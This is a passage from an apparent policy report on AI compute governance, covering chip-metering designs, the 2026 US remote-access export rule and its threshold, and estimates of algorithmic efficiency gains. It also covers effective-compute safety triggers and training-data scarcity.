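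The cheapest design uses counters that already exist. An H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. These counters were never meant to resist an owner who wants to lower the counts, and the paper describes this design as the weakest against a determined adversary.

Another design puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each holding an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design controls chip use more than it measures it, because whoever issues the licences can turn the chip off.

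The third design adds a separate processor, in a sealed enclosure, that monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. One sealed unit is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single successful attack on it defeats the system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip.

None of these is close to general use. The paper cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began at the start of 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper argues for accepting a meter that clearly shows when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, rather than waiting for one that nobody can ever defeat.

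An H100 running at 40% utilisation for 90 days performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so a 10^25 FLOP training run of that length takes around 3,250 chips. Even if every chip had a perfect meter, the regulator would have to collect the readings, work out which chips were training the same model, and separate training from inference, because a count of operations looks the same for both.

Location checks require much less of the hardware. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is but never closer, provided the key hasn't left the chip. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore is no longer in the region. It wouldn't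 identify the building or who is using the chip over the internet.

In the US, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. It was before both houses of Congress in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chipmakers, opposed it. SIA (2026) objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips abroad. SIA's members have an interest in the outcome because they would have to build the mechanisms, but they are right that a system like this needs trials before it goes into every chip. A House committee has backed requirements for location tracking. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

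### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, US export controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who owned them. BIS had told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, since the user received no goods, software or technology. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changes this for advanced AI chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that BIS invites comments after the rule is already in force. (The official text calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order now requires.)

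An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. This group contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. A company counts as coming from one of them if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", summed over all the chips involved. Separate data centres count as one if they share their work as a single pool.

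Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. An exporter therefore can't avoid having knowledge by not asking, and has to find out whether the data centre's customers are companies from these countries. If the data centre can't or won't say, and the exporter doesn't resolve the doubt, the law presumes that the exporter knew.

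The rule also covers compute that somebody else uses on a restricted company's behalf. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might rent 1,000 H100s to a start-up in Singapore, which trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The start-up isn't Chinese, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter with reason to know about the arrangement needs a licence. Exporters therefore now have to ask whom their customers' customers are serving. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

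A data-centre operator also needs a licence if it starts renting installed chips to a restricted company above the threshold, even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already doing this have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centres run by US companies.

Separately, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to prohibited users. The monthly reports for US-owned companies apply here.

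Most of the rule depends on who the customer is, and nobody has to report the size of a training run or the name of a model. The exception, which depends on what the compute is used for, covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products for an online shop. A data centre can provide compute for these without a licence if the compute is used for nothing else and the exporter reports it to BIS. Checking this requires knowing what the chips are doing, because a recommender and a language model can run on the same hardware. The exemption therefore relies either on trusting the customer or on a kind of workload classification that researchers have tested only on cooperative users.

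### What 12 million TPP can train

Dividing the threshold of 12 million TPP by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives 758 chips. The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch put the figure at about 750. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

At 16-bit precision, 758 H100s have a combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they perform 3 × 10^17, and dividing a training total by that rate gives the time it would take:

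| Training compute | For comparison | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 | 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold in the AI Act | 386 days |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B | 4 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in the revoked US order | 10.6 years |

A company just below the limit could therefore train a model the size of GPT-3 in under two weeks, but would need more than a year to reach the AI Act's threshold. In 90 days, a typical length for a large run, its chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of that threshold.

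The limit is low compared with earlier ones. WilmerHale points out that the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports only on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 130 times the capacity of 758 H100s at 16-bit precision.

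BIS says the rule prevents access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The calculation supports this for running models, but only weakly for training them. If a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and the chips reach only 10% of their peak speed when answering users, they would still produce about 80 billion tokens a day, or 80 million answers of a thousand tokens each. A limit of this size makes more sense if the worry is that a military or intelligence agency could make heavy use of a model that somebody else trained.

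The conversion also shows why a limit on capacity can't replace a threshold for training compute. TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, so limiting it only sets a minimum length for a training run of a given size. Developers might not wait a year for a model that could be out of date by the time it was finished, but better training methods can shorten the wait by reducing the compute the model needs.

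The threshold could also cover small runs. As WilmerHale describes it, a restricted company that rented 16,384 H100s for a single day would need a licence, although at 40% utilisation the chips would perform only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A smaller customer could complete a run 17 times that size in 386 days without a licence.

The conversion from TPP to FLOP also depends on the number format. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16 but performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, and the AI Act counts all floating-point operations equally. If the developer trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, 758 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 193 days instead of 386. TPP works well for comparing hardware, but to estimate a particular model's training compute, an official also needs to know how long the run lasted, which number format it used and how well it used the chips.

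### Objections

Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy among the risks of compute governance. The risk seems small if governments monitor only industrial-scale compute and count only chip-hours. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, 758 H100s cost about $33,000 a day, so hardly any private individual will come near the threshold. The privacy risk grows when someone has to determine what the chips are being used for, as the exemption for recommender systems requires, because cloud companies serve hospitals and newspapers as well as AI developers.

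Companies have more to lose from disclosure, because a rival could use a developer's chip-hours to estimate how large its next model is and roughly when it will be ready. Several of the largest cloud companies also build their own models, so the company metering a developer's use may be its competitor. Information could also reach chip suppliers, because the November rule requires data centres to tell them who owns their customers. Sastry and colleagues suggest technology that would let a regulator check a claim without seeing the data behind it. More simply, the cloud company could report only that a customer has crossed a threshold. Either approach would protect trade secrets, but confidential reports also prevent the public from judging whether the regulator is doing its job.

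It is also unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. Its authority comes from a 2018 law on exporting and transferring goods, software and technology, and the agency has previously read that law as not covering the rental of a chip's time. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law.

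BIS replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". When an operator puts installed chips to a newly prohibited use, BIS treats that as a transfer of the chips. It also argues that the 2023 controls already covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, including when the company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that view some past rentals were illegal, and BIS advises the companies involved to report themselves. This will surprise businesses that relied on its earlier advice. But the new rule also covers customers with a tenth of a very large data centre. The 2023 wording doesn't obviously cover them, even if it does cover customers with more than half of a data centre. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing a law.

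The most serious objection is that control over compute concentrates power. BIS decides licence applications case by case and can tell individual companies that they need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five. Under the official text, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower status in the US export system. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so it isn't clear how much BIS itself shaped the policy.

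Sastry and colleagues would limit this power by leaving small-scale computing alone, using advance controls only for risks that justify them, reviewing the controls regularly and giving those affected procedural protections. The November rule leaves small users alone, and BIS is accepting comments for 60 days, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Defenders can fairly say that compute is already concentrated in a few companies and that somebody should be able to check what they do with it. That is a good argument for mandatory reporting but a much weaker one for licensing, because a government that issues licences can also refuse them.

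## When better algorithms need less compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find a better network design, a better way of adjusting the parameters or a better split between model size and data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four in that drop. Most of the remaining factor of 50 came from better methods.

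If efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, a capability that needs C operations today will need

C / g^t

after t years. The required compute falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀(g) years. That is 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if it is 6, 0.8 if it is 16 and 0.6 if it is 60. Researchers have published estimates across this whole range.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become six times as efficient since 2025, a run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, because a developer using 2025 methods would have needed that many operations to get the same result.

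### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula for loss and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

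where Y is the date of the model, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are rates that they fitted to the data. Compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and g is e^(a+b). They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This makes g about 2.7, which people usually round to 3.

The method cannot easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger budgets, because both arrived together. It also assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter whose author worked on this estimate, says that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower. It also gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

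Loss on a fixed text says little about what recent models can do, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress from test scores instead. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. They therefore combined 38 tests and 179 models on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

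where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each model has a capability, each test has a difficulty, and s describes how quickly scores on that test rise. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

They then related capability to training compute C:

capability = k·ln(C) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models that differed in size but not in method, and there was enough data only for the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

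This figure depends heavily on those twelve models. With k from Llama 2 alone, it is a factor of 4 per year, and with k from Llama 3.1 it is 20. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from 1 to 50. A small k means that extra compute improves performance only a little, so more of the improvement is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain Llama 3.1's low k and were suspicious of it, but they had no good reason to leave it out.

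A figure of 3 or 4 times a year may have less support than it first appears to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that come close to it: the 2024 loss estimate, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about 4, and an estimate of about 3 from the falling price of running open models. But the first concerns the compute needed to train a model and the last concerns the price of using one, so their agreement may be partly a coincidence.

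The Epoch AI newsletter estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is a personal judgement that includes post-training, for which there is little public data. The newsletter also gives a reason to doubt the estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two models don't look different enough for that.

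### Gains that grow with scale

One explanation is that some methods help large models far more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Undoing several improvements made since 2017 changed efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, and most individual improvements contributed less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network developers used for text before the Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

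The move from the LSTM to the Transformer behaved differently. At one level of loss, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed a twenty-ninth. The reason is that the two scaling curves have different slopes. If reducible loss falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger, then the efficiency gain grows as

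C^(1 − α/β)

The same invention is therefore worth more each year to a developer who keeps adding compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, and found a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute, the Transformer and the Chinchilla split between parameters and data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over a decade.

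They point out that the value of g depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. For a series of modern Transformers that use the same methods but more and more compute, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow at all relative to a plain Transformer. Both results are correct, so a growth rate means little unless its author states the baseline.

The conclusion rests on very small experiments. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. The study also didn't test training data, which the Epoch author suspects is the main source of recent gains. Still, gains can depend on scale even if the exact figures are wrong, and Ho and colleagues had already raised this point in 2024. They extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain between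 2014 and 2023 but noted that no two models in their data showed a gain that large.

### Catching up with an old model

Catch-up progress is how soon anyone can match a leading developer's result with less compute, such as reaching with 10^24 FLOP a test score that first took 10^25. Frontier progress is how much further the leader can get with the same compute. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well the old methods would have worked at a scale that nobody tried.

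Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured catch-up directly for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on an index of ten tests, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to those records. The median slope across levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

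The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The smaller, newer model took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, so it takes more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

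The slopes vary implausibly, from about 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 at another. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that second level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, according to Scher's data. Grok 3 was probably an inefficient model that happened to set the starting point, since methods did not become ten times as efficient in a week.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, argued in the comments that results spread over such a range can't be reliable. He also pointed out that developers increasingly train for the tests, and that test questions leak into training data. But he agreed that a rate of 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold over the following year, while Shah's forecast works out at about 13-fold.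 Scher's 80% interval for the rate runs from 2 to 200.

Catch-up should usually be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower, unlike the leader, knows that the result is possible, may have read how it was done and can train on the leader's outputs. An official should use a catch-up estimate to predict how quickly a capability will spread, and a frontier estimate to predict how good next year's best model will be. Using 60, a catch-up estimate, for the second purpose would be a serious mistake.

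### Who gains from better methods

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets better performance for the same money. They write the relationship as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is spending in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance that results. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

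The access effect can be very fast. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million. If operations get 1.35 times cheaper each year, the same capability would cost about $1 million after three years if g is 3, or about $130,000 if g is 6.

The performance effect keeps the leader ahead. Imagine a leader with 100 times the compute of a smaller developer, and let g be 6 for both. The smaller developer can match the leader's current model after 2.6 years without buying another chip. But if the leader's compute has grown 4.5-fold a year in the meantime, its newest model has 48 times the compute and 100 times the efficiency of its old one. Its effective compute is 4,800 times higher. The ratio between the two developers' effective compute is

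(g^t × C₁) / (g^t × C₂) = C₁ / C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are their amounts of training compute. Efficiency cancels out, so progress that everyone shares doesn't change who is ahead. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest runs gain most, the leader's advantage grows even faster than this.

A leading developer can lose its advantage in several ways. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, and once the leader is near it, everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A smaller developer might have better methods and keep them secret, and efficiency differs a lot between models even within one company. Leaders can also give away their advantage by publishing a model's parameters.

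It is also uncertain how much of the frontier's progress comes from compute. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in loss to scale and the rest to algorithms. The 2025 benchmark study gives a more even split. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 with no extra compute. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with other estimates.

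The Epoch AI newsletter reports that, over the year before it appeared, models improved without much growth in training compute. If that continues, a large training run will become a weaker sign that a model is at the frontier. But even fast progress in methods would break the link between large training runs and frontier models only if the new methods worked about as well with little compute as with a lot, or if the largest developers could not use them.

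### How long a fixed capability stays expensive

The leader's advantage does not help a government that wants to stop people from reaching a particular capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how long it would be before two much smaller amounts of hardware, each at 40% utilisation, could produce it: 758 H100s, which is roughly the most that a company from a restricted country can rent without a licence under the November 2026 rule, and a single H100.

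| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Falls tenfold | Trainable in 90 days on 758 H100s | Trainable in 90 days on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.4 years | 9.5 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 2.5 years |

The first column of times also shows how long it takes until the capability can be reached with less compute than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Faster chips would shorten the times in the last two columns.

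The single-chip column is the least reliable because it assumes that g stays the same over a 30,000-fold reduction in compute. Ho and colleagues say their work offers no compelling evidence that extremely small models can be trained to match much larger ones. If many gains appear only at large scale, the decline in required compute will slow as runs get smaller. The 758-chip column requires only a 43-fold reduction, close to what developers have already achieved.

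These times are short compared with how long it takes to build controls. The estimates cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* imply that meters built into chips would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. Even at g = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP after eight. Somebody could then train a model with that capability in 90 days on 77 H100s after the shorter delay, or on five after the longer one. The meters could still measure the largest runs of the 2030s, but to control that capability they would have to cover clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

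### "The Closing Window"

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI development by controlling compute. Barnett starts from a plan proposed by Scher and others. Both Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the plan, countries would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would check that rival countries were complying.

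Barnett lists fifteen developments that could defeat such a plan or make it much more costly, including smuggled chips, training spread over many small clusters, governments that refuse inspections and economies that come to depend on AI. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the legal limit, so governments have to lower it. Eventually, developers can train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Compute controls would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

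Barnett gives no date for this and says there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take. The table gives a rough idea of how much this uncertainty affects the timing. If such a model would take 10^28 FLOP today instead of 10^26, the time to reach any given piece of hardware increases by 4.2 years at g = 3, but by only 1.1 years at g = 60.

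Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The upper end is Scher's figure for catch-up, which is fast partly because a stronger model already exists to learn from. The plan is meant to prevent anyone from training the first dangerous model, so there would be no such model to learn from. Existing legal models could still help, but the frontier estimates, with central values from about 3 to 10 times a year, seem a better guide to how long the limit would hold.

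The plan might also slow the algorithmic progress that threatens it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could hold back better algorithms, because researchers often can't see that a method is valuable until they try it at large scale. A ban on large runs would stop those trials. But Barnett warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, and then restrictions on human researchers would achieve little. It is unclear which effect would be larger. The Epoch author thinks a shortage of training compute would slow such automated research, but not necessarily stop it.

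By Barnett's standard, the plan fails if anyone anywhere trains even one catastrophically dangerous model, or a weaker model that someone could modify to become dangerous, so even a small unmonitored cluster is a problem. Barnett acknowledges that the measures are less useful to governments that will accept much more risk, such as those that mainly want companies to report what they are doing.

The argument is stronger where it doesn't depend on g. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a few can run it. If a company publishes the parameters, or somebody steals them, other people can use the model without training one themselves. A threshold on training compute can delay this, but has no effect once the parameters are out.

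### Effective compute as a trigger

Some AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework aimed for sixfold. These policies were voluntary, and all three companies have since rewritten them. The thresholds in the AI Act and the revoked US order are instead set in operations, with no adjustment for efficiency.

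The trigger is attractive because it responds to better methods as well as bigger runs. If a company's training compute stays the same and g is 3, its effective compute increases fourfold in about 15 months, but a trigger based on FLOP alone would never go off. If the company's training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, it has to test about every six months.

An outside auditor could estimate the FLOP count from chip records but could hardly check the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Measuring that gain requires training one series of small models with the old methods and another with the new ones, testing both on the same text, and extrapolating both sets of results to the size of the real run. Only the company has the methods and data to do this. It also chooses the reference model, the text and the scale of the comparison, and each choice can change the result.

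In the benchmark study, a year of progress with no extra compute counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute if k comes from Llama 2, and a 20-fold increase if k comes from Llama 3.1. The fourfold increase only just reaches Anthropic's original trigger. Both figures are defensible readings of the same public test scores, so a company that wanted to avoid a round of tests could do so without lying.

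Companies have not always explained their estimates. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, in its policy, put gains from post-training at about threefold a year, called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

The definition of efficiency fails for distillation. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and then distils it into one that performs almost as well for a tenth of the compute. By the definition, efficiency has risen tenfold. But the company can't use distillation to get the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model from another 10^25 FLOP run, because it has no stronger model to distil from.

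Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's early policies had a second trigger that called for new tests after every three months of further fine-tuning. This rule is cruder, but an outsider can check it using only the dates of the tests.

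## When data changes the relationship

In the Chinchilla formula, the data penalty B/D^β depends only on D, the number of training tokens. The formula assumes every token is new to the model and equally useful. In practice, developers can run short of text, and a model learns far more from some text than from the rest. Two models trained on the same number of tokens can also learn quite different things.

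### More compute than text

Suppose a developer has only 5.8 trillion tokens, the amount that suited a run of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier worked example. It spends any further compute on larger models that read the same text once. The refitted formula then gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Compute that gives the same loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 10^25 |
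| 10^26 | 0.067 | 7 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 0.055 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 10^28 | 0.049 | 4 × 10^26 |

The shortage hardly matters at first, but by 10^28 FLOP the developer uses 25 times as much compute as it would need with unlimited text. The reducible loss cannot fall below 0.045, because the data penalty stays the same however large the model gets.

The developer can also train on the text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarise the effect with a formula for effective data:

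D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text and sixteen are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16.

This formula is too generous to heavy repetition. It implies that another pass always helps at least a little, but some of the models got worse when they read the same text too often. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this with small models, of at most 2 billion parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

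2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is five or six. With half a billion unique tokens, their fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, or about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that point, more compute raised the predicted loss however they divided it within the range they had tested.

The order of the repeats mattered too. Some of their runs finished all the passes over one part of the data before starting on the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with runs that had the same model size, amount of data and number of passes, and therefore the same FLOP count. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 nats per token, many times the reducible loss in the table above.

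Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and a better recipe can change the result. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited their training data to 200 million tokens. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value. Weight decay continually shrinks the parameters, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered it further. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss their methods could reach with unlimited compute.

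That estimate extrapolates from a dataset about 1/29,000 the size of the one in the table, so it may not hold for leading models. But it shows that developers can partly replace text with compute if they change their training methods. How much a given number of FLOP achieves on a fixed body of text therefore depends on those methods, which outsiders usually can't see.

### Has the text run out?

Kim and colleagues cite growth of about 3% a year in web text, against fourfold growth in pre-training compute. In *Will we run out of data?*, later updated with data to 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate when demand for data will catch up with supply. They put the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume that 10% to 40% of it is good enough to use after duplicates are removed,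 and that repeating this data in training makes it worth up to five times as much. This gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, and would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers kept training smaller models on more text than the compute-optimal amount, they would use the whole stock about a year sooner, with a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

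These dates still look reasonable. If leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks said, the compute-optimal amount of text is about 58 trillion tokens, a seventh of the effective stock. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in another 2.4 to 2.8 years.

A shortage of text doesn't seem to have slowed the leading models by 2026. They have kept improving, and no published measurement appears to link any slowdown to a lack of data. This is fairly weak evidence, because developers keep their datasets secret and gains from other methods could hide a slowdown in pre-training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) claims that compute is no longer the primary bottleneck, though it also proposes a remedy for the shortage.

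One remedy for the shortage of human-written text is to train models to write new text based on human sources. Models can produce enough of it; Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer patterns in human writing, a problem researchers call model collapse. Synthetic data has worked best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it is still unclear how far generated data can be used to pre-train the next leading models. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably overcome the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from less text.

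### Better text for the same compute

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect, and their choice of what to keep has a large effect on model performance. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a competition to measure this effect in *DataComp-LM*. Researchers pick training text from a pool of up to 240 trillion tokens, then train a model with a fixed design and settings, so any difference in the scores comes from the text.

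In one set of experiments, every model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 280 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Their scores on the MMLU exam ranged from 35% to 44%, depending on how the training data was filtered. After correcting for guessing, this gap is about what Mertens and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in compute, although their figure comes from a harder version of the exam and mostly from better models.

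Li and colleagues also did a larger training run on their best dataset. The resulting model scored 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. The two models differ in more than their data, so the fixed-recipe comparison is better evidence that filtering matters, although people often quote the 6.6 figure as the gain from better data.

Researchers express such a gain as a compute multiplier. If one dataset has a multiplier of 2 over another, a developer using it needs half the compute to reach the same score. Measuring the multiplier properly takes many training runs, because a dataset that is better at one scale might be worse at a larger one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained 53 models for each dataset, at 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

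Newer filters still improve on older ones. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects text using patterns of activity inside an existing small model. The alternatives needed 1.27 to 2.42 times as much compute to reach the same average accuracy on six tests. The method picks text to suit chosen tasks, so the saving may be smaller on others.

Strict filtering also makes the shortage worse. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the best dataset from *DataComp-LM* keeps only 2.1% of the original pool. Li and colleagues put its size at 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through it would support a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the AI Act's threshold, and four passes would support 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with more compute than this has to accept worse text, repeat the good text more often or find more good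 text elsewhere. Results from small runs with very selective filters may therefore not carry over to the largest runs.

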